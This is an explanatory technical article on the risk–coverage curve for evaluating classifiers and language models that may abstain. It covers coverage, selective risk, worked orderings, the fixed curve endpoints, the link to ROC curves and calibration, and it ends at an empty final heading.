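# The risk–coverage curve: measuring how well a system chooses when to abstain

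## What are coverage and risk, and how is the curve drawn?

The risk–coverage curve is a graph for evaluating systems that may decline to answer. It plots the error rate on the cases a system answers against the share of cases it answers, as the system becomes more or less willing to answer. Most of the literature on it belongs to a branch of machine learning called selective classification, selective prediction, or classification with a reject option, where "rejecting" a case means abstaining from answering it.

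An ordinary error rate measures how often a system is wrong when it must answer every case, so it can mislead when the system may abstain. *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar, 2010) found that, contrary to a common assumption, comparing classifiers without a reject option does not amount to comparing them with one. On one synthetic dataset, a support vector machine classified about 87% of all cases correctly and a random forest about 85%, but the random forest was more accurate when each declined half of the cases. The risk–coverage curve shows such differences, which depend on discrimination, a system's ability to rank its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence.

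### An answerer and a rule for abstaining

One everyday example is a machine that reads the numerals on bank cheques, which C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation described in a 1957 paper (reprinted in Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, 1977). A read head turns each magnetic-ink numeral into an electrical signal. The machine computes how strongly the signal matches each possible character and picks the strongest match. If worn or smudged printing makes two characters match almost equally well, the machine can withhold its answer and leave the numeral for a second scan or a human reader. One rule Chow mentions is to reject a numeral whenever the second-best match exceeds a fixed fraction of the best.

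The machine therefore has two parts, one that answers and one that decides whether to release the answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, write this as a pair $(f, g)$, where $f$ is an ordinary classifier and $g$ is a selection function that accepts or rejects each case. In practice $g$ usually combines a confidence score, which is a number attached to each answer, with a threshold. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, list the two separately. The system answers if the score reaches the threshold and abstains otherwise. In the cheque reader, the score is the gap between the best match and the runner-up, and the fixed fraction sets the threshold.

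Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, require only that the score rank the cases, so that a higher score means at least as much trust in the answer. It need not be a probability. One of the two scores they tried is the largest output of a neural network's final layer, where the outputs are positive and sum to one. Some researchers object to treating those outputs as probabilities because of poor calibration, meaning that the stated confidence doesn't match how often the answer is right. That objection doesn't matter here, because a badly calibrated score can still put the cases in a good order. Their other score comes from running the network several times with random units switched off and measuring how much its output varies; less variation gives a higher score. A score may also come from outside the answering system. Some papers instead use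 an uncertainty score, and the system answers when that score is low.

### The quantities

Suppose a system faces $n$ cases. Let $s_i$ be the confidence score of its answer to case $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $t$ be the threshold, and let $\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$ be 1 if the score is at least $t$ and 0 otherwise.

Coverage is the fraction of all cases that the system answers:

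$$c(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$$

Risk is the error rate among the answered cases only. The literature often calls it selective risk:

$$r(t) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]}$$

The denominator counts the answered cases, so risk has no value when the system answers nothing.

Generalised risk has the same numerator but divides by all the cases, answered or not:

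$$G(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t] = c(t)\,r(t)$$

The full-coverage error rate is the error rate when the system must answer every case:

$$r_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

It does not depend on the threshold or on the scores. At full coverage, risk and generalised risk both equal $r_0$.

Risk and generalised risk are easy to confuse, and papers do not always make clear which one "error rate" refers to. Risk is the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the system answered, while generalised risk is the probability that a case drawn from all cases, answered or not, gets a wrong answer. If a cheque reader answers 800 numerals out of 1,000 and misreads 100 of those 800, its coverage is 0.8, its risk is 100/800 = 0.125, and its generalised risk is 100/1,000 = 0.1. Traub and colleagues explain that risk matters to a patient whose diagnosis the system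 has accepted, while generalised risk matters to someone judging the system as a whole, before it has accepted or rejected anything.

These formulas simplify the general definitions in two ways. First, they count every wrong answer as one error, whereas those definitions allow any loss function. For image segmentation, where a system labels each pixel, a graded measure of overlap makes more sense than scoring each answer as right or wrong. Second, they use a sample of $n$ marked cases. El-Yaniv and Wiener define coverage and risk as averages over the whole distribution the cases come from. Nobody knows that distribution in full, so the fractions computed from the sample estimate those averages.

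### Drawing the curve

One threshold gives one pair of coverage and risk, an operating point. The curve collects the operating points for all thresholds. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, set out the computation, which needs only a sort and a running count:

1. Obtain an answer and a confidence score for every case, including the cases that the system would normally decline. A run under this condition is a forced-answer pass. An image classifier needs no special arrangement for it, since it always has some label that it ranks first.
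2. Mark each answer right or wrong.
3. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
4. Start with the threshold just above the highest score and lower it until it admits one case, then two, and so on down to all $n$.
5. After the $k$-th case, count the wrong answers so far. If there are $L_k$ of them, record coverage $k/n$ and risk $L_k/k$.

The result is $n$ points, one for each case, with coverage running from $1/n$ to 1. The curve plots these points with coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical. Another way to draw it is to compute coverage and risk at a series of thresholds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on abstention in scientific reasoning, defines its curve this way, sweeping the threshold from 0 to 1. If the steps are fine enough to separate every pair of different scores, the sweep covers every operating point that a threshold can produce.

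The two methods differ only when cases have equal scores. Tied cases cross the threshold together, so a sweep leaves a gap in the curve there, while the case-by-case procedure still records a point after each case. Franc and colleagues break ties by the position of the cases in the dataset, which is harmless when ties are rare. When many cases share a few round scores, part of the curve then reflects the arbitrary order of the dataset.

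Because the curve plots risk against coverage and leaves out the threshold, it can compare methods whose scores have unrelated scales. A threshold of 0.9 on one score has no counterpart on another, but 60% coverage means the same for both. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using the same trained network. At 60% coverage, the error was 10% with the score from the final layer and more than 20% with the score from repeated random runs. Comparing risks at the same coverage is called comparison at matched coverage.

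### A worked example

Suppose a system answers ten cases, gets seven right (R) and three wrong (W), and its scores put them in this order, from most to least confident:

R R R R R W R R W W

Call this ordering A. The full-coverage error rate is 3/10. Applying the procedure gives one row for each case that the falling threshold admits.

| Cases answered | Case just added | Wrong so far | Coverage | Risk | Generalised risk |
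|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | R | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | R | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | R | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | R | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | W | 1 | 0.6 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | R | 1 | 0.7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | R | 1 | 0.8 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | W | 2 | 0.9 | 2/9 ≈ 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | W | 3 | 1.0 | 3/10 = 0.3 | 0.3 |

The table omits the scores because its rows depend only on the sequence of R and W, which would be the same for any ten numbers in the same order.

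Risk stays at zero for the first five cases, jumps at the sixth, falls with the seventh and eighth, and rises again with the last two. A risk–coverage curve can therefore fall as coverage grows, as this one does between coverage 0.6 and 0.8. If the risk over the first $k-1$ cases is $r$, a wrong answer in position $k$ raises it by $(1-r)/k$, and a right answer lowers it by $r/k$. Both steps shrink as $k$ grows, so the left part of a measured curve tends to be jagged and the right part smoother. Generalised risk never falls, because it rises by $1/n$ with each wrong answer and stays level with each right one.

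The table, read from the bottom row up, shows how many right answers a system gives up as it declines more cases to lower its risk. Declining its two least confident cases removes two wrong answers and no right ones, and its risk drops from 0.3 to 0.125. To remove the last error, it must decline three more cases, two of which it had right. Evaluations often quote individual rows of such a table. For example, *Knowing When Not to Answer* gives the risk at coverages of 0.8 and 0.9, which for ordering A would be 1/8 and 2/9.

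Suppose the sixth and seventh cases in ordering A had the same score. A threshold could then produce a coverage of 0.5 or 0.7, but nothing in between. The case-by-case procedure would still give a risk at coverage 0.6, which would be 1/6 if the wrong answer came first in the dataset and 0 if the right one did.

### Origins and other versions of the graph

The reject option predates the curve's name by half a century. In his 1957 paper, *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, Chow derived the best rule for the cheque reader in two ways. One assigned a penalty to each kind of outcome, and the other used no penalties but minimized the error rate at a given rejection rate, which is already a comparison at matched coverage. In his 1970 paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, he argued that a complete description of a recognition system's performance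 must give its error rate at every rejection rate. By then, engineers had used such error–reject curves to compare recognition methods and to design an optical page reader. Chow also observed that errors seldom fall by as much as rejections rise, since some of the answers a machine withholds would have been right.

The "error rate" in Chow's 1970 paper is a share of all the characters that reach the machine, so it corresponds to generalised risk. His acceptance rate is coverage, and his error rate for a "forced decision" is $r_0$. For ordering A at a rejection rate of 0.2, Chow's error rate would be 0.1, while a modern risk–coverage curve would show 0.125.

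El-Yaniv and Wiener named the risk–coverage trade-off in 2010. They noted that most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method, and that none had characterised the best trade-off any method could achieve. Their graph puts risk on the horizontal axis and coverage on the vertical, the reverse of the layout above. Their curve is a theoretical frontier for a whole learning problem, separating the pairs of risk and coverage that some learning algorithm can reach with high probability from those that none can. The curve from ordering A, by contrast, belongs to one system with one confidence score. Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the framework to deep neural networks in 2017. They define the curve as risk as a function of coverage, and they drew theirs from validation data by computing both at many thresholds.

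Medical and biological papers often use the accuracy–rejection curve, which plots accuracy, $1 - r$, against the rejection rate, $1 - c$. A point at coverage 0.8 and risk 0.125 therefore moves to rejection 0.2 and accuracy 0.875. The curve starts on the left at the accuracy of a system that rejects nothing, and a good curve rises as the system rejects more and its risk falls. Nadeem and colleagues, who worked on predicting disease from gene activity, described two ways to choose a classifier from the graph. A user who needs a certain accuracy can look across the graph at that height and take the classifier with the lowest rejection rate, while a user who can tolerate a certain rejection rate can take the most accurate classifier at that rate. According to Traub and colleagues, another related curve, the error-retention curve, corresponds to plotting generalised risk against coverage.

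## Why do the two ends of the curve say nothing about discrimination?

The system answers every case at the right end of the curve and none at the left end. Changing the confidence scores cannot move either end, so the ends don't show whether the scores order the cases well. Changing the scores can move any point in between, as long as some answers are right and some are wrong.

### Full coverage

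At full coverage the threshold is no higher than the lowest score. Every indicator $\mathbf{1}[s_i \ge t]$ then equals 1, and the formula for risk becomes

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i \cdot 1}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i = r_0$$

At full coverage, the scores don't affect the risk, because they only set the order in which the wrong answers were counted, and a sum is the same in any order. El-Yaniv and Wiener likewise note that their general definition of risk reduces to the ordinary error rate when the selection function accepts everything.

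Ordering A from the worked example was R R R R R W R R W W. Reversing it gives W W R R W R R R R R, which is close to the worst possible ordering. After five cases, the reversed ordering has a risk of 3/5 and ordering A has a risk of 0. After all ten, both have a risk of 3/10.

Curves for the same answers also get closer as they approach full coverage. At coverage 0.9, the two orderings differ only in which one case they leave out, and their risks are 2/9 and 3/9. With 1,000 cases and 300 wrong answers, leaving out one case gives a risk of 299/999 (0.299) if its answer was wrong or 300/999 (0.300) if it was right. Comparing scores at very high coverage therefore shows little about which is better, even when their quality differs greatly.

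The right end of the curve measures how good the answers are, which is separate from discrimination. On one of Nadeem and colleagues' synthetic datasets, linear discriminant analysis and a linear support vector machine had almost identical accuracy when neither rejected anything, so they would look equal at the right end. But the support vector machine was better at rejection rates between about 3% and 45%, and linear discriminant analysis was better beyond that.

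### Zero coverage

When the threshold is above the highest score, every indicator equals 0 and the system answers nothing. Generalised risk is then $0/n = 0$ for any set of scores, because the system gives no wrong answers. Risk is $0/0$, which is undefined.

Plotting a point at zero coverage requires choosing a value for the risk, and authors have chosen different ones. El-Yaniv and Wiener set it to zero, remarking that a selection function trivially achieves zero risk by rejecting the entire input space. They wanted a harder guarantee, zero risk on some positive share of the cases. They proved that this is impossible in general for linear classifiers, because under some distributions any learner that guarantees zero risk has to reject everything. Nadeem and colleagues in effect also set the risk to zero. They assign every classifier an accuracy of 100% at a rejection rate of 100%, so all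 their curves meet at that point.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) sets accuracy to 0 when coverage is 0, which makes the risk 1. Under another convention, the risk at that point is 0. Neither value is a measurement, because there are no answers to score. The choice matters little in the paper's analysis, which defines the best possible accuracy, and a system's shortfall from it, only for coverage above zero.

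Others leave out the zero-coverage point. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, state that a system that always abstains has zero coverage and undefined risk. *Knowing When Not to Answer* defines risk only at thresholds that admit at least one case, and Franc and colleagues' curve starts at coverage $1/n$ by construction. Omitting the point seems safest because it puts no invented value on the graph.

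An invented value can also change the area under the curve. If a straight line joins the first measured point to a risk of 1 at zero coverage, the area is larger by $1/(2n)$ than if the line runs to a risk of 0. This difference is usually negligible, but it can matter when the area is small. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) tested classifiers on 917 images of cervical cells, so $1/(2n)$ was about 0.0005, while the whole area for their best system was 0.0022. They avoided the problem by integrating from $1/n$ to 1 and dividing by the width of that interval. They report this choice because it gives slightly larger values than an undivided integral.

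### Just right of zero

At the first measured point the system has answered one case, so its risk is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. A system that gets seven answers in ten right would start at 0 seven times in ten even if its scores were random numbers. So the fact that ordering A starts at 0 and its reversal starts at 1 doesn't show which ordering is better.

The effect of a wrong answer at the top also fades slowly. Traub and colleagues show that a wrong answer in position $j$ contributes $1/k$ to the risk at every later position $k$. If the most confident answer is wrong and the next nine are right, the risk goes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to 1/10, whether the test has ten cases or a million. Generalised risk is steadier because it can never exceed coverage, so it must shrink to zero as coverage does.

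Traub and colleagues found a case of this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. One system made 446 errors, and the four it made most confidently produced the first four peaks of its risk curve, up to a coverage of about 0.27. The photographs behind such errors were highly ambiguous or had the wrong label, so the far left of a curve may reflect a labelling mistake.

Two curves with similar ends can differ greatly in between. Albzour and Lam compared the better of two neural networks with an ensemble that averaged the outputs of both networks. They found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, so the right ends of the curves were close, and both curves started at a risk of zero. But the single network made its first error at a coverage of about 18%, and the ensemble at about 73%.

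### What keeps the ends fixed

The left end is always the same for every abstention rule, because a system that answers nothing makes no errors. The right end is at the same $r_0$ for every rule only if the rules are applied to the same cases and the same answers, and withholding some answers doesn't change the others.

An evaluator can easily break the requirement of using the same cases by accident. If an evaluator discards one of the three wrong answers in ordering A as unusable, $r_0$ falls from 3/10 to 2/9, though no answer has improved. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, met this problem when they tested language models on factual questions. Some outputs broke the required format or repeated themselves, so they contained no valid answer to attach a confidence score to. Zhang and colleagues kept only the questions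 for which every method compared gave a valid output. Most of the failures came from models that had not yet had further training, so counting failures as wrong answers would have penalised mainly those models. The drawback is that $r_0$ then describes only the questions that every method answered validly.

Terven and colleagues kept the answers the same by freezing one language model, collecting one set of candidate answers from it, and giving that set to three different scorers. This isn't possible with every confidence score. Traub and colleagues observe that the choice of score generally affects the classifier too. For instance, some scores require a specially trained network, which may give different answers.

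Even a step meant only to adjust confidence can move the right end of the curve. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a single constant before converting them to probabilities, which doesn't change that network's top-ranked answer. But Albzour and Lam point out that scaling two networks separately and then averaging their outputs may change the ensemble's answer.

Repeating the same procedure can also cause small shifts. Zhang and colleagues generated new answers for each of three confidence scores, in nine combinations of model and dataset, with settings that should have given identical answers. They then subtracted the number of right answers that had become wrong from the number of wrong answers that had become right. The net change was zero in 25 of the 27 comparisons. In the other two it was 0.25% and 0.32% of the answered questions, which they reasonably treat as negligible.

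A threshold applied after the system has answered meets the last condition, because withholding one answer doesn't change the others. Abstention inside the answering process may not meet it. For example, training a model to abstain can change the answers it still gives. Such a model also gives no answer to the questions it declines. As Zhang and colleagues note, its curve therefore stops at the model's own coverage and has no right end without a forced-answer pass.

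"Fixed" here means only that the end is the same for every abstention rule, not that a model settles there as it trains. The arithmetic above doesn't show whether training drives a model toward always answering or never answering.

### Scores that reward an end

An evaluator who wants one score for a system that may abstain has to decide how much an abstention is worth. Zhang and colleagues point out that this value is implicit in common scores.

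Overall accuracy is the number of right answers divided by the number of all cases, or $c(1-r)$. It gives an abstention the same credit as a wrong answer. Releasing one more answer can raise this score but never lower it, so never abstaining maximizes the score for any ordering. Terven and colleagues note that when mistakes and abstentions score the same, a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right.

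The rate of wrong answers, which papers on language models often call the hallucination rate, is generalised risk. It gives an abstention the same credit as a right answer. Withholding an answer can lower this rate but never raise it, and a system that always abstains scores zero. The abstentions need not be well chosen to lower the rate. If the system in ordering A withheld five of its ten answers at random, its expected rate of wrong answers would fall from 0.3 to 0.15, while its expected risk would stay at 0.3.

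Some papers subtract the rate of wrong answers from overall accuracy, which places an abstention midway between a right answer and a wrong one. Releasing an answer that has probability $p$ of being right then changes the expected score by

$$\frac{p - (1-p)}{n} = \frac{2p-1}{n}$$

The change is positive when $p$ is above one half. A system therefore does best by never abstaining if each of its answers is more likely right than wrong, and by always abstaining if each is more likely wrong than right. A heavier penalty for mistakes raises the break-even probability, which Terven and colleagues set at 0.65 and 0.85 in their main tests. Averaged over these two settings, the component they trained to select answers scored better than a simpler confidence filter on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, but worse than always abstaining.

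Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the model that ranks higher depends on the score used. One model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The table also includes the difference between the two scores.

| | Low-coverage model | High-coverage model | Better model by this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 5% | 80% | |
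| Risk | 1% | 10% | Low-coverage |
| Overall accuracy | 4.95% | 72% | High-coverage |
| Rate of wrong answers | 0.05% | 8% | Low-coverage |
| Accuracy minus rate of wrong answers | 4.9% | 64% | High-coverage |

None of these rows shows which model is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Risk doesn't include a value for abstentions, or the number of questions the low-coverage model declined in order to reach its 1% risk.

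Suppose the test has 10,000 questions. The low-coverage model answers 500 and gets 5 wrong, while the high-coverage model answers 8,000 and gets 800 wrong. A fair comparison at 5% coverage would count the errors among the high-coverage model's 500 most confident answers. As Zhang and colleagues say, that model might also reach 99% accuracy there. But the totals in the table would be the same whether those 500 answers were all correct or all wrong.

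## How does the shape between the ends show discrimination?

As the threshold falls, the system answers cases in order from most to least confident. If the score orders them well, nearly all the early answers are right, so the curve stays low for most of its length and climbs near the end. If the score is unrelated to correctness, errors occur at a steady rate and the curve stays near $r_0$. The slope of the generalised risk curve is exactly the error rate of the cases that the system is just starting to answer.

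### The slope of generalised risk

Admitting the $k$-th case raises coverage by $1/n$ and generalised risk by $e_k/n$. The slope of that step is therefore $e_k$, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Over a longer stretch, from coverage $a$ to coverage $b$, the slope is

$$\frac{G(b)-G(a)}{b-a} = \frac{\text{wrong answers admitted between } a \text{ and } b}{\text{cases admitted between } a \text{ and } b}$$

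In ordering A (R R R R R W R R W W), generalised risk rises from 0 to 0.1 as coverage increases from 0.5 to 0.8. The slope is 1/3 because one of the three cases admitted there is wrong. Between 0.8 and 1, generalised risk rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the slope is 1 because both cases admitted are wrong.

In a large test, even a short stretch holds enough cases to give a meaningful error rate. Let $m(c)$, the marginal error rate, be the error rate of the cases that the system admits at coverage $c$. Then $m(c)$ is the slope $G'(c)$, and because $G = c\,r$,

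$$r(c) = \frac{G(c)}{c} = \frac{1}{c}\int_0^c m(u)\,du$$

Risk is the average of the marginal error rates so far. Differentiating it gives

$$r'(c) = \frac{m(c) - r(c)}{c}$$

Risk rises with coverage exactly when the newly accepted cases have a higher average loss than those already accepted, and falls when their average loss is lower.

Because risk is an average, it can hide how bad the newest cases are. Suppose a system has a risk of 5% at coverage 0.8 and 14% at full coverage. The error rate in the last fifth of the cases is

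$$\frac{0.14 - 0.8 \times 0.05}{0.2} = 0.5$$

Someone deciding whether the system should answer those cases needs the 50% figure, since it is the chance that each extra answer will be wrong.

Risk can also rise while the marginal error rate falls. If the risk so far is 0.1 and the marginal error rate drops from 0.4 to 0.3, the new cases are still worse than the average, so the risk keeps rising. The drop still shows a fault in the ordering, because the system admitted a worse group of cases before a better one. Swapping the two groups would lower the curve over the range they cover. On a graph of generalised risk, the fault appears as a stretch where the curve gets less steep.

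Franc and colleagues prove the general version of this. For a fixed classifier, admitting cases from lowest to highest conditional risk gives the lowest risk at any coverage. When answers are simply right or wrong, conditional risk is the probability of error given everything the system can observe about the case. Any score that puts the cases in the same order works as well, and they call such a score a proper uncertainty score. With one, the marginal error rate never falls as coverage grows, apart from sampling noise.

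### Three reference curves

The slope rule gives the curves for three extreme orderings of the same answers.

If the system abstains at random, the marginal error rate is $r_0$ at every coverage, and so is the average. The expected curve is therefore a flat line at $r_0$. A curve measured from random scores would fluctuate around this line, mostly at the left, where coverage is low.

Perfect ordering puts every right answer first. Right answers make up a fraction $1 - r_0$ of the cases, so the marginal error rate is 0 up to that coverage and 1 after it:

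$$r_{\text{perfect}}(c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } 0 < c \le 1 - r_0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{c - 1 + r_0}{c} & \text{if } c > 1 - r_0 \end{cases}$$

The worst ordering puts every wrong answer first, so the marginal error rate is 1 up to coverage $r_0$ and 0 after it:

$$r_{\text{worst}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < c \le r_0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{r_0}{c} & \text{if } c > r_0 \end{cases}$$

Every possible curve for a given set of answers lies between the perfect curve and the worst one. For ten cases with three wrong answers, the reference values and the values for ordering A are as follows.

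| Coverage | Perfect | Ordering A | Random (expected) | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.3 | 0.333 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Ordering A matches the perfect curve except at coverages 0.6 and 0.7. Its only fault is ranking one wrong answer above two right ones. By coverage 0.8 the system has given both of those right answers, and no ordering could do better, since a system with seven right answers must give at least one wrong answer if it answers eight cases. Each point on the curve depends only on which cases the system has answered, not on how they are ordered.

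The perfect and worst curves both depend on $r_0$. A system with $r_0 = 0.05$ has an expected risk of only 0.05 even if it abstains at random, so a low curve alone doesn't show discrimination. Judging discrimination requires comparing the curve with the reference curves for the same $r_0$. A curve well below the flat line shows that the score helps separate right answers from wrong ones. Wherever the curve is above the line, the answers the system has kept include more wrong ones than a random selection of the same size would on average.

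### Reading the shape

Along a flat stretch, the marginal error rate equals the risk, so the newly admitted cases are wrong as often as the earlier ones. A flat stretch at zero is ideal because the system has made no errors yet. Along a flat stretch above zero, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and declining those cases would reduce coverage without reducing risk. The curve ends at $r_0$, so it must rise somewhere after any flat stretch below $r_0$.

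A late, steep rise is a good sign because it means the wrong answers are concentrated among the least confident cases. At full coverage the slope of the risk curve is $m(1) - r_0$, where $m(1)$ is the error rate of the least confident cases. If $r_0$ is 0.2 and the slope at the right end is 0.3, then $m(1)$ is 0.5, so about half of those answers are wrong. The slope there can't exceed $1 - r_0$, the value for perfect ordering.

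Spikes at low coverage come from confident errors, but a tall spike may represent very few of them. Multiplying the risk by the number of cases answered gives the number of errors. In a test of 1,000 cases, a risk of 0.5 at coverage 0.002 is one wrong answer out of two, which could easily be due to chance or a mistaken label. A risk of 0.3 at coverage 0.2 is 60 wrong answers among the 200 cases with the highest confidence scores, which suggests that some kind of error systematically gets high scores. Plotting generalised risk beside risk, as Traub and colleagues do, makes the difference easy to see.

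When two curves cross, the better score depends on the coverage. Ordering B, R R R R R R W W R W, has the same seven right and three wrong answers as ordering A. At coverage 0.6, B has a risk of 0 and A has 1/6, so B is better for a user who will accept only the six highest-ranked answers. Both have a risk of 1/7 at coverage 0.7. At 0.8, B has a risk of 1/4 and A has 1/8, so A is better for a user who needs eight answers. The two orderings also have the same number of misplaced pairs. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and each ordering ranks the wrong answer higher in two of them.

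If the curves have different right ends, they may instead cross because one system answers more questions correctly while the other is better at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. This may be true of the random forest and support vector machine that Nadeem and colleagues compared, since the less accurate of the two became the more accurate when each declined half of the cases.

### The same orderings in the ROC plane

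Another common graph for judging a score is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It treats the right and wrong answers as two groups and plots the share of one group that passes the threshold against the share of the other. Out of $n$ cases, $n(1 - r_0)$ have right answers, and the system accepts $nc(1 - r)$ of those. It also accepts $ncr$ of the $nr_0$ wrong answers. The two shares are

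$$\text{right answers accepted} = \frac{c(1-r)}{1-r_0}, \qquad \text{wrong answers accepted} = \frac{c\,r}{r_0}$$

provided that some answers are right and some wrong. With right answers accepted on the vertical axis and wrong answers accepted on the horizontal, a good score gives a curve near the upper left corner. Random abstention gives the diagonal, since it accepts both groups at the same rate. Perfect ordering goes straight up the left side and then across the top. For ordering A at coverage 0.8, the system accepts all the right answers and a third of the wrong ones.

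The conversion also works in reverse. If $y$ is the share of right answers accepted and $x$ the share of wrong ones, then coverage is $c = (1 - r_0)y + r_0 x$ and risk is $r = r_0 x / c$. An ROC curve and $r_0$ therefore contain the same information as the risk–coverage curve, but without $r_0$ we can't recover either coverage or risk.

One curve dominates another on the ROC graph if it is at least as high everywhere, and on the risk–coverage graph if it is at least as low everywhere. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020) proved in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* that for any two models of equal accuracy, whatever scores they use, one model's curve dominates on the ROC graph if and only if the same model's curve dominates on the risk–coverage graph.

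The proof compares the models at the same coverage. Suppose both models answer 800 of 1,000 cases and one makes fewer errors. That model must also have accepted more right answers. Because the models are equally accurate, they have the same totals of right and wrong answers, so the better model also accepted a larger share of its right answers and a smaller share of its wrong ones. Its point on the ROC graph is therefore above and to the left of the other model's. ROC curves never go down as they move right, so the worse model's curve can't be higher at the better model's point. If one model has the lower risk at every coverage, its ROC curve is therefore at least as high throughout. Conversely, if it had the higher risk at even one coverage, the other model's ROC curve would be higher somewhere.

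When two systems differ in accuracy, the totals differ and the argument no longer holds. For example, changing the eighth case in ordering A, its least confident right answer, to a wrong one gives R R R R R W R W W W. The new system's risk is the same as A's up to coverage 0.7 and higher after that, at 0.25 against 0.125 at coverage 0.8 and 0.4 against 0.3 at full coverage. Yet its ROC curve is better. Before accepting any wrong answer, the new system accepts five of its six right answers (83%), while the original accepts five of seven (71%). To accept every right answer, the new system has to accept a quarter of its wrong ones, while the original has to accept a third.

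Ding and colleagues did the same thing on a larger scale. They trained a DenseNet neural network on CIFAR-10, then altered its recorded answers for 10,000 test images by making the least confident right answers wrong. Each altered version is no more accurate than the original at any threshold. With 300 answers changed, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, and the area under the risk–coverage curve got worse by more than a third. But the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random right answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, rose from 93.7% to 98.1%. It rose because the changed answers had low scores, which reduce this area when the answers are right and increase it when they are wrong.

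They conclude that ROC comparisons between models with different accuracy are meaningless or misleading, and may reward designs that lower accuracy. That is right for choosing a system to use. But the ROC curve measures how well a network's scores separate its own correct and incorrect answers, and the altered network's scores do this better. The risk–coverage curve combines the quality of the answers with the quality of their ordering, so a lower curve doesn't show better discrimination unless the curves' right ends match.

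The same difficulty affects their study of network size. Larger networks had better risk–coverage results but did worse on a measure based on the precision–recall curve, another graph for judging how well a score detects errors. Ding and colleagues attribute this to large networks making fewer errors but assigning high confidence to more of those that remain. That may be true, but the precision–recall measure also tends to fall when errors become rarer. Random scores would give a value of about $r_0$, so some of the decline would occur even if discrimination stayed the same.

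### Calibration and discrimination

The risk–coverage curve uses only the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which depends on their numerical values. Suppose an evaluator replaces every score $s$ with $\varphi(s)$, where $\varphi$ is strictly increasing. Then $s_i \ge t$ exactly when $\varphi(s_i) \ge \varphi(t)$, so the threshold $\varphi(t)$ accepts the same cases that $t$ did, with the same coverage and risk. For example, halving every score could ruin the calibration of a well-calibrated system, but it would not change the curve.

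Ding and colleagues give two extreme examples. A system that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for choosing what to decline. If another system gives every right answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer 0.9, it orders its answers perfectly, but its calibration at 0.9 is terrible because none of those answers are right. Ding and colleagues prove that a score is perfect in both respects only if it is 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, which requires knowing in advance whether each answer is right.

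The curve stays the same only if the rescaling is strictly increasing. Histogram binning, a calibration method, replaces all scores in a range with one value, which creates ties. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binning because the system can then only choose at random among the tied cases.

Temperature scaling is a subtler exception. It keeps the order of the outputs within each case, but the score is the probability of the top class. With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how cases rank by that score. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with the raw outputs $(-2, -3, -3)$ for one case and $(0, -0.1, -3)$ for another. At a temperature of 1, the top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512, so the system admits the first case before the second. At a temperature of 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, and the order reverses. In the first case, both other classes are a moderate distance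 from the top class, while in the second, one is close and the other is far behind. A higher temperature gives distant classes more weight, so it lowers the top probability by different amounts in the two cases.

They argue that such swaps are rare because the two probabilities are equal only at isolated temperatures. This argument is weak, since the example shows that a pair can stay swapped after the temperature passes the crossing point. Their experiments are better evidence. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling consistently improved calibration for three sizes of network but left the distance to the perfect-ordering curve largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced that distance most. Averaging can reorder cases because it adds information about whether the networks agree.

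### The gap to perfect ordering

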